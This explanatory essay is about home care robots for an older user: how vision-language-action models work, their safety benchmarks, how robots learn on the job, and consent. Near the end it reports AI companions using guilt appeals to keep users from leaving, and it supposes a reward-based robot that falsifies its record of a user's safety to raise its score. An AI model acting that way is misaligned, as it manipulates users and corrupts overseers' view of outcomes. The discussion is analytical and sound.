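Most of the current excitement about home robots concerns vision-language-action models. Such a model is one network that takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. Designs differ, but a common one works as follows:

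1. The cameras supply images and the user supplies an instruction, such as "put the tablets on the table". Some models also receive a written description of the robot's body.
2. The network divides the images into small patches and the text into pieces of words, and turns each patch and piece into a list of numbers.
3. A vision-language backbone, which earlier training on pictures and text has shaped, combines these lists. The numbers for the patch that shows the box now also reflect the word "tablets".
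4. An action decoder turns the result into a short series of movement commands for the arm and hand. It often starts from random numbers and corrects them over several passes until they form a usable movement.
5. The robot carries out some or all of these commands, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

The model computes A = π_θ(I, ℓ, b), where A is the series of commands, I the images, ℓ the instruction, b the description of the body and θ the frozen weights. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes such a model. To move it to a different robot, its developers replace the description of the body, which includes details of the arms and how often the robot accepts commands, but don't change the backbone or the decoder.

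Such a network can often handle an object that was not in its training data, although it learns nothing from doing so. The training data included many boxes, bottles and packets, and the network's weights came to capture features that these share, such as flat sides, edges and places where fingers fit. A new box produces internal numbers close to those for familiar boxes, so the decoder produces a similar grasp. The backbone also links words with appearances, so the instruction "pick up the green box" can work even if no robot in the training data ever lifted a green box.

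*Qwen-VLA* gives two more reasons why its model works in new surroundings. The training images included both simulated and real scenes. In later training by trial and error, the model's score depended on completing the task, so it gained nothing by relying on the look of the simulator. All of this training happens before the robot is delivered, so a robot that drops a transparent bottle today is just as likely to drop it under the same conditions tomorrow, unless someone updates the model.

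### Frozen models in unfamiliar places

In an unfamiliar home, the objects, furniture, lighting and layout are all new to the robot. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested robots running its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. The robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though not always on the first attempt.

Benchmarks are more systematic, but their test scenes are not people's homes. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models with frozen weights on tasks in conditions both like and unlike those of their training. The models generalised only to a limited extent, and larger models did not consistently score higher, so a maker cannot rely on model size alone to make a robot work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

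The final stage of training may be part of the problem, because training a broad model on a narrow set of tasks may make it less general. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), researchers tuned vision-language-action models on 50 demonstrations with varied object positions. Performance still fell clearly when they changed the objects and positions in testing. A general vision-language model, given only a verbal explanation of its available movements and no demonstrations, largely kept its performance under the same changes. On the original tasks, the tuned models needed about 30 demonstrations to match it. A company that tunes its robot in a showroom kitchen could therefore make it perform worse in Ruth's kitchen, even as it improves in the showroom.

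Success also depends heavily on the task. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls an entire humanoid. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the company's own success rates for it:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
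| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |

An average of these would be useless to Ruth, because the robot will probably manage if her tablet is on the table but will fail more often than not if the tablet has rolled onto the floor.

Another DeepMind result in Utomo's article shows how much of the difficulty is physical. The planning model ER 2 scored 74.0% when a human operator carried out its instructions by remote control and 60.0% when a vision-language-action model did. The 14-point gap roughly measures the physical skill a fetching robot needs in addition to the understanding that Sloman required of an adviser.

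### Respecting the limits of the body

A robot can also do harm by following an instruction its body cannot carry out safely, such as lifting a full pan with a gripper made for cups. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading AI models recognise such limits. Their Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts.

The text part contains 319 scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and judge how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would change the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on naming the type of injury, but the best models reached only 74% on judging the effects of actions. Another part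 uses 287 short generated videos of accidents about to happen. The models recognised risks less well in the videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

The remaining part deals with the robot's body. Each of its 164 items pairs a generated picture with a written limit, for example that the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. The model has to point to the objects that the robot can handle within the limit, and pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across the models. Among the top models, some of the most frequent errors involved the shape and type of the gripper.

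These rates do not predict accidents in a kitchen, because Jindal and colleagues kept only pictures with at least one forbidden object and tested whether models would point at objects such as a heavy box, not lift them. They also showed that makers can reduce the problem before delivery. They trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, teaching it to list the objects in the picture, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. Its violation rate was then lower than that of any of the major models.

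Newer models do much better. In April 2026, Graesser and Xu's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* presented the planning model of that name as DeepMind's safest for robots so far. That claim compared it with earlier models and did not guarantee a high standard. On tests the company published in July, it followed safety instructions only 47.2% of the time, according to Utomo's article, while its successor, ER 2, reached 97.9%. The score for detecting people within a metre rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. The July scores may not measure the same thing as the 2025 violation rates, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, but the gain between the two planning models is large.

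The remaining failure rate is still significant for a machine that works every day. If a robot met ten such limits a day and failed at the July rate of 2.1%, it would break a limit about once every five days. The test items are probably harder than what a robot meets on an ordinary morning, so the real rate could be much lower.

### What fixed competence requires

The great advantage of a fixed robot is that test results stay valid for as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. To use this advantage, the maker has to declare a range of use that specifies the tasks, objects, kinds of home and users. In its model card for ER 2, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to apply the model to safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A company that let ER 2 choose Ruth's heart tablets would very likely be outside its supplier's declared range.

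Testing before delivery must therefore cover that range, in the kind of place where the robot will be used. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would limit each approval to one robot, one class of task and one site, and would not accept evidence from a care home as grounds for use in a private household. That is strict, but CompanionAble's difficulties in a prepared test home suggest why a robot's record in one building is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. The proposal allows frozen robots more autonomy than robots that learn on site, because a frozen robot's behaviour is less likely to drift from what the assessors saw.

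A fixed robot can change without learning anything. DeepMind launched ER 1.6 in April 2026 and, as Utomo notes, scheduled its shutdown for the end of August. Any robot that relied on it over the internet would need a different planning model within five months. For Ruth, that would amount to having a new robot delivered, and the maker would have to repeat the tests.

The robot must also recognise requests outside its range. ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark described on Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, tests whether a planning model refuses tasks that break its limits, stops when a person comes too close, holds back tasks that the action model is unlikely to manage, and asks a human when an instruction is unclear. In Eide and Holt's example, a care home resident asks for insulin, and the robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request without upsetting the resident. They cite the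 violation rates from ASIMOV-2.0 as evidence that leading models fail at this, but those rates concern pointing at objects under physical limits, and a robot that respects such limits could still hand over the insulin.

Finally, the maker has to be honest about what the robot cannot do. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' ability to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and that the company has not tested the models on every make of robot. An engineer can act on such a warning, but Ruth is unlikely to read it, so her robot has to tell her about a limit when it affects her.

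Suppose the pharmacy changes supplier, and Ruth's heart tablets arrive in a white box instead of a blue one. The spoken reminder still works, unless its script mentions a blue box. A robot with hand-built planning looks for the blue box and, if it was designed carefully, stops when it finds none. A carelessly designed one that accepts anything blue of roughly the right size may bring her the sleeping pills. A robot with a frozen vision-language-action model will probably grip the white box without trouble, because it resembles thousands of other boxes. But the robot would grip and deliver the wrong medicine just as smoothly, so a good grip is no evidence that the box contains the right one.

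The maker should therefore have tested the robot with packaging from several suppliers, with boxes that look alike, and with an empty cupboard. In Ruth's kitchen, the robot should compare the name and strength on the label with the entry in its memory. If they do not match, or it cannot read the label, it should leave the box where it is, tell her what it cannot confirm, and offer to call her daughter or the pharmacist. It is better to check on the day the box arrives than at 8 a.m., when the call may go unanswered and a refusal could make her miss a dose.

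Once the pharmacist has confirmed the tablets, Ruth's daughter can add the new name to the robot's list, and the next morning the robot brings the white box. It has stored a new fact without learning a new skill. If the new tablets come in a bottle with a childproof cap that the robot cannot open, changing the list will not help, and Ruth will need someone else to open the bottle until the robot's maker supplies a version that can.

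## Learning on the job

A robot that learns on the job might learn to open Ruth's childproof cap without a new version from its maker. Her daughter could show it how to press and turn, it could practise on an empty bottle, or another robot of the same make could pass on the movement after working it out. People also call it learning when a robot merely notices that Ruth gets up later on Sundays. These kinds of learning differ greatly in how much they change the robot and how hard it is to correct a mistake.

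### Four kinds of learning

| What the robot gains | Data it needs | What changes inside it | How to undo an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updated user model: Ruth gets up at nine on Sundays | Records of what she does, or her answers to questions | An entry in its memory | Correct or delete the entry |
| A new routine made of existing skills: bring the tray when the microwave is on | A few instructions, or an example of the activity that should start the routine | A rule that links a condition to some actions | Edit or delete the rule |
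| A new or better physical skill: open a childproof cap | Demonstrations, corrections and attempts that someone has marked as successes or failures | The weights of a network, or a store of examples | Restore an earlier version and lose whatever else it has learned since, or train it again |
| A skill that other robots learned | Attempts that the maker collects from many robots | The weights, which the maker replaces from a distance | The maker sends the old version back to every robot |

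Undoing an error in this sense repairs only the robot and does not replace the glass it broke or make up for the dose Ruth missed in the meantime.

Updating the user model barely counts as learning on the job, because a new entry, such as the user's waking time, is a stored fact like an appointment. A taught routine is harder to classify. The maker can't test every combination of triggers and actions that families will think of, and the robot reaches level 2 once it carries out a combination that nobody could have checked before delivery.

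### Teaching a routine

*Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that the ACCOMPANY project also built, which let older people and their carers teach its robot, Care-O-bot 3. The robot worked in an ordinary three-bedroom British house. Ceiling cameras tracked where people were, and about 50 sensors monitored things such as the fridge door, taps, toilet and bed.

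The "Teach Me" part runs on a laptop. The user first chooses what the robot should do and then when it should do it. To set up a medicine reminder for 5 p.m.:

1. The user selects the action of going to wherever the user is and presses a "learn it" button.
2. The user types the words that the robot should speak and presses the button again.
3. The user chooses a diary event, instead of an event in the house or someone's location, and enters 17:00.
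4. The screen shows the complete behaviour. The user corrects it or presses "make me do this from now on".

A template then turns these choices into two rules. The first rule says that if it is 5 p.m. or later and the reminder is still due, the robot goes to the user, speaks, and marks the reminder as given. The second rule says that if it is between midnight and 5 p.m. and the reminder is marked as given, the robot marks it as due again. Without the second rule, the robot would give the reminder only once. Few people would think to add this rule, so the template includes it. However, a template covers only the types of job that its designers foresaw.

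Rules like these can go wrong even though they are easy to read. The first one records that the robot has spoken, not whether anyone has taken a tablet. Suppose Ruth gets her reminder at 8 a.m. and takes her tablet, and at 9 a.m. her daughter moves the reminder to 10. Because the time is now between midnight and the new reminder time, the robot, under the template as published, marks the reminder as due again. At 10 it tells Ruth to take a tablet she has already taken. A medicine reminder therefore needs a record of doses as well as a record of what the robot has said. It also needs priority over other routines. All routines that users teach have the same priority, and when two are ready at once the robot picks one at random, so the reminder about the heart tablet might have to wait while the robot deals with a tray.

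The "Show Me" part lets the robot recognise activities that no single sensor detects. The user types a label such as "preparing food", presses a start button, prepares some food, and presses another button when finished. The system records the state of the sensors throughout, and the program C5.0 works out if-then rules that separate these moments from others. When the rules later give a probability above 50%, the system assumes the activity is happening. The user can build the activity into a routine, such as coming to the kitchen whenever someone is preparing food. In one example on the system's test screen, with the microwave on and the kettle off, the rules gave "preparing food" a probability of 80% and "preparing a hot drink" 0%.

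Twenty people aged 20 to 67, 16 of them women, tried Teach Me. None could program. Each taught the robot three routines of increasing difficulty and could ask an experimenter for help. The system averaged 79.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which Saunders and colleagues take 68 as neutral. All 20 thought they would be able to teach the robot, and 12 did not want someone else to set it up completely in advance.

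This is good evidence that people without technical training can teach a robot a routine in one session with help nearby. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, who is 15 years older than the oldest participant, because older participants found the system harder to use. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system may suit carers and relatives better. No participants took a robot home, so the trial can't show whether the routines still made sense a month later. Show Me was tested only in a pilot with three informal carers aged 58 to 66, who gave it an average score of 75.83.

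### Learning when to help

Helping someone with a physical task is harder than running a routine whenever its condition is true, because the helper has to decide, moment by moment, whether to step in. In *When and How to Help*, Soh and Demiris (2013) had a smart wheelchair learn when to step in from a person who was already helping. Their motivating example was an occupational therapist teaching a child to drive. The child gets frustrated with too little help and comes to depend on it with too much.

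Their system learns two things from a demonstration. One model estimates the probability that help is appropriate in the situation x, which includes the driver's joystick commands, the chair's speed and the distances to obstacles. The other predicts what the helper would do, as a forward speed and a turning speed. The chair helps if

p(help | x) ≥ 0.5,

and then carries out the predicted action. The first model learns throughout the demonstration, including from all the moments when the helper leaves the driver alone. The second learns only while the helper is in control.

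Both models are Gaussian processes, which make predictions based on how similar the present situation is to earlier ones and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. To keep up in real time, the system stores at most 400 examples. If a new situation closely resembles a stored one, the system adjusts the model without storing another example. When the store is full, the system removes the least useful example.

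Soh and Demiris first tested this in simulation, with a robot driver that had trouble making sharp right turns. After one demonstration lap, the model scored about 0.95 on a measure called AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of needing help to a random moment when the demonstrator was helping than to a random moment when the demonstrator was not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. How often the chair makes the right decision also depends on the threshold, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that it is right 95% of the time.

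They then had 12 able-bodied adults drive a real children's wheelchair around an office. The drivers averaged 48.5 seconds a lap with normal steering and 76.7 seconds when the researchers restricted their right turns. With a human helper, they took 44.6 seconds. With the model, which had learned from that one assisted lap, they took 56.1 seconds, 27% less than with restricted steering and no help. The model intervened at the two sharp right turns but not at gentler ones.

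Everyone drove the laps in the same order, with the model's lap last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also designed the drivers' limitation, and it stayed constant. A child learning to drive gets better, and Soh and Demiris leave open how the model should then reduce its help. Ruth might instead need more help over time. A robot that learned in March how much support she needs to stand up could be giving her too little by November.

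### Getting better through practice

A person can teach the wheelchair in one lap because steering takes only two numbers at a time. Gripping, pouring and folding are much harder to learn, and vision-language-action models now do so partly from their own attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained 16 two-armed robots that shared a single model. They worked as follows:

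1. The model learned to copy human demonstrations. The result is the reference policy.
2. A second network, the critic, studied stored records of demonstrations, earlier attempts and deliberate exploration of what can go wrong. An attempt counted as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. From these, the critic learned to estimate how promising an action is in a given situation.
3. Training shifted the model towards actions that the critic rated highly, while keeping it close to the reference policy.
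4. The robots went to work. When an attempt needed correcting, a person took over, and the robots' own actions and the person's corrections both went into a shared record.
5. A central computer went on training with a mixture of old and new records and sent the updated model to every robot after each 50 training steps.

The third step aims at a new policy of this form:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

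Here, s is the situation and the instruction, a is a short series of movements, Q is the critic's rating, and λ sets how far the ratings can move the model from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two grips on a bottle, the critic rates them 0.9 and 0.6, and λ is 0.1. The first grip then becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. If λ were 1, it would be only about 1.35 times as likely.

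The results were:

| Task | Demonstrations only | After training on stored records | After four hours at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restocking a freezer | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Restocking an open cooler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Brewing tea | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Making fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
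| Making a cocktail | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The shop tasks are scored by ordinary success rates. The other four tasks take several minutes each and are scored step by step, with half credit for a step that needed a second try, so 0.89 for tea does not mean that 89 pots in 100 came out perfectly. Nearly two thirds of the average gain came from the stored records, before the robots went to work. Learning on the job, which took about 60 hours of robot time, then raised the average from 0.88 to 0.95. That gain is still large because it removed more than half of the remaining shortfall.

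Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, tell good actions from bad ones in a simpler way. Their critic predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. If it predicts 100, and ten steps later it predicts 70, the robot is 20 steps further ahead than expected. They label each action as better or worse than expected and train the model on both kinds. In use, the model always receives the "better" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

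This method cut failures by about half on the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry. In another test, aimed at one specific error, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

### Skills from other robots and from remote operators

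Few households would tolerate 1,200 attempts at a T-shirt, so it makes more sense to spread the practice over many robots, as *Learning while Deploying* does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this to 96 robots. When one fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its camera and joint recordings from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the shared model on those more often. A robot that fumbles a lid can therefore improve from another robot's successful grip, and the model never copies the actions of a failed attempt.

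On a task that required packing a phone in several stages, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the skill had passed from some machines to others. However, those robots faced the same task, whereas Ruth's kitchen would add new bottles, lighting and worktops. People also had to mark every attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back afterwards. In a home, somebody would have to do the same, or the robot would have to judge its own work.

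Some makers use remote operators to help robots learn on the job. 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, in October 2025 at a price of $20,000. If NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a company employee looks through its cameras and controls it remotely, and the company can use the recording to train the robot. At the launch, 1X said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval and that owners could put parts of the home off limits.

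When an operator controls NEO, the maker gets ideal data, since it shows the right movements in a real kitchen, and the owner gets the washing-up done. But most of the competence NEO shows is then the operator's, as in the Wizard of Oz studies. A family watching NEO load a dishwasher needs to know whether an operator is controlling it. If they think the robot is working by itself, they may leave it unsupervised to do a job it has never done without an operator.

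### Technical requirements

A home robot has to learn from few examples. One lap was enough for the wheelchair and a few button presses were enough for a reminder, but the T-shirt took hundreds of attempts. Someone who needs help with a childproof cap may also be unable to show the robot how to open it. It makes sense for the maker to supply difficult hand movements, which many homes need, and for the household to teach the facts and routines that only its members could know.

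A robot must also keep its old skills as it learns new ones. A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training it to open bottles can make it worse at carrying cups, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues mix old records with new ones. While the robots are at work, the researchers freeze the part of the model that handles images and language and update only the part that produces movements. Amin and colleagues restart from the original pretrained model before each round and train it on all the data collected for the task so far, which they found useful for avoiding gradual drift.

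An average can hide such losses. Wang and colleagues' method averaged 0.85 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for a method that learns from successful attempts and human corrections, but it scored lower on brewing tea, at 0.60 compared with 0.64. That difference may be due to chance, but a maker should still repeat the tests for every skill after each update. A robot that keeps learning in Ruth's home therefore needs a short set of checks it can run in her kitchen, such as lifting an empty cup.

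Practice is only useful if the robot sometimes tries something new, and some of those attempts will go wrong. Neither of the two large practice systems solves this problem for a home. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't explicitly model safety, and Amin and colleagues' robots rely on a little randomness and human help to discover new solutions. The wheelchair had a better safeguard for its purpose, a separate program that prevented hard collisions whatever the learned model did. Ruth's robot needs limits of this kind on speed, force and the objects it may practise with, and nothing it learns should be able to loosen them. It can practise on an empty bottle when nobody else is in the kitchen, but it shouldn't experiment with heart tablets or with its grip on Ruth's arm.

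The robot also has to tell a preference from a mistake. If Ruth puts her cup on the left of the sink every day, she probably wants it there, but if she leaves the gas on twice, she does not want the robot to learn that the gas stays on. The robot often can't tell the difference from behaviour alone, so it must be able to ask her, but rarely enough that she keeps answering.

### How people respond

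Beer, Prakash and colleagues (2017), in *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot*, showed 12 people aged 68 to 79 a robot that failed to turn off a light and then learned to do it by trial and error. Four people had a positive first impression, three had a negative one, four had a mixed one, and one answer was unclear. Seven complained that the robot was slow, because three tries seemed a lot for a light switch. Seven said it was fine for a robot to make mistakes while learning, and another four agreed as long as it did not damage the home. Several compared the robot to people, who also make mistakes when learning.

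The researchers found it worrying that no participant mentioned that the robot might hurt them. They had told participants they could stop the robot at any time, which may have reassured them. Either way, people's patience with a learning robot can't serve as a safety measure. The participants watched only one lesson, which ended in success, so the study is little evidence of how they would feel after a month of failures. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, people's ratings of one learning robot fell over repeated sessions.

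Seeing a robot learn may affect how much people trust it. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) describes an experiment designed so that everyone sees the same final performance, but some first watch the robot download its skills and others watch it learn by trial and error, from demonstrations or from a person pressing a green or red button. The researchers hypothesized that people would trust the robot more after watching it learn. In the final performance, the robot cuts a banana with a sharp knife and picks out medicines, succeeding about 80% of the time. Participants can press a stop button, which is a good idea because it shows whether they interrupt the robot when they should.

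For home use, knowing what a robot can't do is more valuable than liking it. A daughter who has taught a robot to open one bottle, for example, might easily assume that it can now open all of them. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) studies nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours of older adults as they teach a pair of robot arms over three visits. On the last visit, they invent their own tasks. Among other things, the study compares how well they expect the robot to perform with how well it does.

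### Recording, consent and responsibility

Robots need records to learn, and people don't want much of what happens at home recorded. In the house where Teach Me ran, the database kept a history of sensor readings, including those from the toilet and the bed. Camera-based learning records more, because robots that practise upload complete attempts, including video. The amount of recording should match the kind of learning. To learn a reminder, a robot needs only a time and a sentence, so it has no reason to film Ruth's mornings. Video for learning a grip can show her hands and the bottle but leave out her face. She should also be able to see and delete what the robot has stored. Once her video has helped to train a model that thousands of robots share, deleting the file does not remove its effect from the model's weights, and she needs to know this before she agrees.

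Ruth's agreement doesn't cover her visitors. A nurse who comes to change a dressing may not notice a camera in the robot's wrist, and a grandchild can't weigh the consequences of being recorded. The simplest rule is for the robot to stop recording for training when someone else arrives, and to signal with a light or a spoken notice when it starts again. Remote operation needs a stricter rule, because a person is looking into the room. Everyone present should know before the operator connects, and any of them should be able to refuse.

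Dementia makes it harder for a person to give lasting consent to being recorded. They may understand the recording on Monday and forget about it by Thursday, so a signature on the day of delivery is not enough. The robot or a carer should explain it again in simple words, and a relative's permission should not outweigh the person's own distress at being filmed. A robot that treats habits as preferences can also hide symptoms. If a man with dementia starts to skip lunch, it will stop offering the meal, and his family may miss an early sign that he is getting worse.

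A household also has to decide who may teach the robot. The methods above tend to assume that the teacher is right. Amin and colleagues, for example, label every human correction as good, which is reasonable when trained operators make the corrections but less so when Ruth's grandson does. Anyone might be allowed to show the robot where the cups go, but only Ruth and people she has named should be able to change what it does with her medicine. The robot should also record who taught it what.

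Family members may also teach the robot routines concerning Ruth that she would not have chosen. Saunders and colleagues suggest one that texts her carers if she has been in bed for more than 12 hours and nobody has been in the kitchen. This could save her life after a fall, but it also reports on her. Respecting her self-determination, her power to decide about her own life, requires at least that she knows about the routine and can discuss it. In the Teach Me trial, 17 of the 20 participants were comfortable with a robot telling someone else about an unresolved problem in the house, such as a running tap, but this does not show that they would be comfortable with it telling someone they were still in bed.

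When a robot acts on a bad lesson, responsibility should fall on whoever controlled what it learned. The maker decides what the robot can learn and which limits stay fixed, so it should be responsible if the robot can learn something dangerous from ordinary use. Someone who deliberately teaches the robot a harmful routine should be responsible for that, although the maker still has to explain why the robot accepted it. The maker is also responsible if the lesson came in an update from other robots, since nobody in the home taught it. Legal limits on robots that change after sale may divide responsibility differently, but any fair division requires a log that separates what the maker installed, what the household taught and what the robot inferred.

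### Ruth's three late mornings

Suppose the robot reminds Ruth to take her heart tablet at 8 a.m. as usual, but on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday she takes it at 9:50, 10:00 and 10:10. The robot's update rule sets the due time to the average time of the last three doses. On Thursday it says nothing at 8 and tells her at 10 that her tablet is due.

Her doctor might really have moved the time, or Ruth might prefer a later start. She might also have had a cold, or a flat battery in her hearing aid. A more careful robot would work out how likely a real change is. Say there is one chance in 100 that someone has moved the time this week, and that a real change would produce three late mornings with a probability of 0.9. If she is otherwise late one day in ten, and each day is independent of the others, three late days in a row have a probability of 0.001. Then

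P(moved | three late mornings) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90.

A cold lasts longer than a morning, so late days tend to come together. If that makes the probability of three late mornings without any change of time 0.02, the same formula gives about 31% instead of 90%.

Even if the robot knew exactly when Ruth usually takes her tablet, it would not know when the tablet is due, because the due time comes from the prescription. It also can't determine from her average dose time whether a later time would be good for her. Averaging can also make the reminder drift. If Ruth usually takes the tablet 20 minutes after the reminder, each update based on her latest doses will make the reminder another 20 minutes later. After nine updates, it would have moved from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. without Ruth ever wanting a change.

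The robot should therefore keep the due time separate from everything it learns about her mornings. It can learn that she is sleeping later this week and that she hears it better from the left side of the bed, but it still reminds her at 8. If the tablet is still in its box later on, the robot follows her pharmacist's instructions for late doses or offers to call and ask. By Wednesday it should also ask whether the time has changed. If she says she has a cold, it makes a note that expires after a few days. If she says she wants to take the tablet at 10 from now on, it offers to call the pharmacist and leaves the due time at 8 until someone with permission confirms the new one.

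If the robot has already learned the wrong time, the way to correct it depends on how the robot stored it. In a system like Teach Me, Ruth's daughter can open the rule, see 10:00 and change it back. If a network learned the time from videos of Ruth's mornings, it has no separate entry for 10:00 that she could edit. The maker would have to restore Sunday's version of the network, and if the robot had learned to open the childproof cap on Tuesday, it would have to learn that again.

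## What it means for a robot to act from concern

A robot that has learned all about Ruth's mornings could use that knowledge for almost any purpose, but a level 3 robot uses it for her welfare. On most days it would behave much like a robot that obeys orders, satisfies preferences, displays sympathy or tries to keep its user engaged. It would behave differently when one of those aims conflicts with what is good for her.

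### Four behaviours that resemble concern

An obedient robot does what its user tells it to do. Suppose Ruth takes her heart tablet at 8 a.m., forgets that she has, and asks for it again at 9. The obedient robot brings her a second dose. A robot acting from concern tells her that she has already had today's tablet, because a double dose could harm her. What it should do if she insists is a separate problem. The obedient robot also has no reason to help if Ruth falls and can't speak, because she can't tell it to.

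A robot can satisfy Ruth's preferences without waiting for orders, by working out what she wants and supplying it. But people can want things that are bad for them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. On that view, concern is a way of satisfying preferences, but the robot still can't go by what Ruth wants at the moment, because she may want the fish in her fridge without knowing that it has gone off.

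A robot can easily display sympathy. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* describes a lifting aid that moves a patient and then asks compassionately whether the new position is comfortable. If the machine does nothing when the patient says no, the question is only a display. By contrast, a robot that silently turns on the hall light whenever its user gets up at night helps without displaying sympathy.

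Many people also want a robot to show concern. In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, older adults who discussed a talking robot mostly found its voice and face insensitive, and one wondered whether it could show empathy after a worrying family visit. A robot can show concern and also act from it. However, a warm manner is weaker evidence of concern in a robot than in a person. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it draining to show emotions they don't have, which tends to keep what they show closer to what they feel. Showing emotion need not put any such strain on a robot.

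Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, and makers have commercial reasons to increase it. The makers of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Knox and colleagues also cite an analysis of popular AI companions, which found that they commonly responded to goodbyes with guilt appeals or hints that the user would miss something by leaving. Suppose Ruth is putting on her coat to have lunch with a friend. A robot that maximises engagement might tell her how lonely it will be without her, while one acting from concern would wish her a good lunch and remind her to take her keys. Both robots would talk to her on an evening when she had no other company, and her daughter might not notice any difference for months.

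Knox and colleagues present their links between causes and harms as hypotheses for others to test, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots. It shows that companion software can behave this way, but not how often home robots do. Their definition of harm is still useful for robots. They ask whether people are worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A robot could make Ruth less lonely and still harm her, if a better design would have let her go to lunch.

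### Three readings of concern

"Acting from concern" can mean at least three things:

- Reliable service: the robot reliably does what serves the user.
- Welfare as an aim: the user's welfare is among the robot's own aims, and the robot does not pursue it as a means to something else.
- Feeling: the robot feels something for the user.

Reliable service, an aim to promote someone's welfare, and feelings can each occur without the others. A robot that follows a fixed rule can serve Ruth reliably in a narrow range of conditions without having any aim that concerns her. A robot that aims at her welfare can fail because it is clumsy or wrong about what is good for her. And a robot with feelings, if anyone ever builds one, could be fond of her, as a dog might be, and still be unable to help.

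Claims about a robot's reliability, its aims and its feelings need different evidence. A family can check that the service is reliable by recording what the robot does. To find out what the robot aims at, an engineer has to know how it selects its actions, or at least test it in situations where different aims would lead to different actions. There is no agreed test for feeling in a machine.

The formula for level 3 fits the second reading, because it ranks actions by the user's expected welfare and does not mention feeling.

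### Where a robot's motives come from

Someone builds or trains every robot, so it may seem odd to speak of a robot's own aims. Aaron Sloman addressed a closely related question in his 2009 paper *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, where he argued against the common assumption that an agent adopts a goal only because it expects a reward from reaching it.

With reward-based motivation, the agent adopts a goal because it predicts that reaching it will bring something it values, such as food, pleasure or a higher score. With architecture-based motivation, a built-in mechanism produces a motive whenever it detects certain conditions. The mechanism works like a reflex, but produces a goal instead of a movement. The agent may then plan how to reach the goal, or drop it for something more urgent, but it does not have to expect any benefit. Evolution can favour such mechanisms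 for their useful effects even if the animal knows nothing about those effects. For example, a kitten can chase a leaf without working out that chasing leaves will make it a better hunter.

Suppose Ruth's robot sees her steady herself on a chair with both hands. In an architecture-based design, seeing this directly gives the robot the goal of finding out whether she is dizzy. In a reward-based design, the robot adopts the same goal because it predicts that its score will rise when she sits down safely.

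This distinction clarifies the second reading. If the reward-based robot could raise its score just as well by altering the record of whether Ruth sat down, it would have no reason to prefer helping her. Her welfare is then a means to the score. An architecture-based motive doesn't depend on a further reward, so a robot with one can aim at Ruth's welfare without getting anything out of helping her.

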